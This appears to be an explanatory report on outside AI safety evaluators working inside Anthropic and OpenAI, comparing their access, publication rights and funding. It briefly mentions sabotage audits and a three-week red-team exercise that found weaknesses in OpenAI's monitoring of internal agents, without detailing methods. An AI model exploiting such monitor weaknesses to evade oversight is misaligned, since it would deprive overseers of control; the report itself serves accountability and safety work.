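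Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes much closer to the promise. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may describe the cuts and say whether it thinks they were justified. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must be independent of the company and may not, for example, own its shares.

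OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

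The agreements differ most in what each company can keep from the public.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Confidential information, under an informal understanding |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | Any of its own non-public evidence |
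| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Information in a few agreed categories |
| SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | Material for a narrow question about biological risk | The results, since SecureBio needs permission to publish |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |

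So far, outsiders have mostly gained agreements. OpenAI said its evaluators' reports would come later, and Apollo's four-month project still had no start date in mid-November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. But inside access has produced results in another case. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

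Funding for evaluators is also unsettled. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay them if the labs don't. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million, but smaller groups may find it hard to turn down a lab's money.

Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

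Suppose the researcher's friend worked at OpenAI and told Apollo that the grader receives only final answers. Apollo couldn't publish that on her word alone, but it could ask to see the code and the grader's stored inputs and report what it found. If OpenAI refused to share the records or confirm the claim, Apollo could at least tell readers that it had been unable to settle the question.
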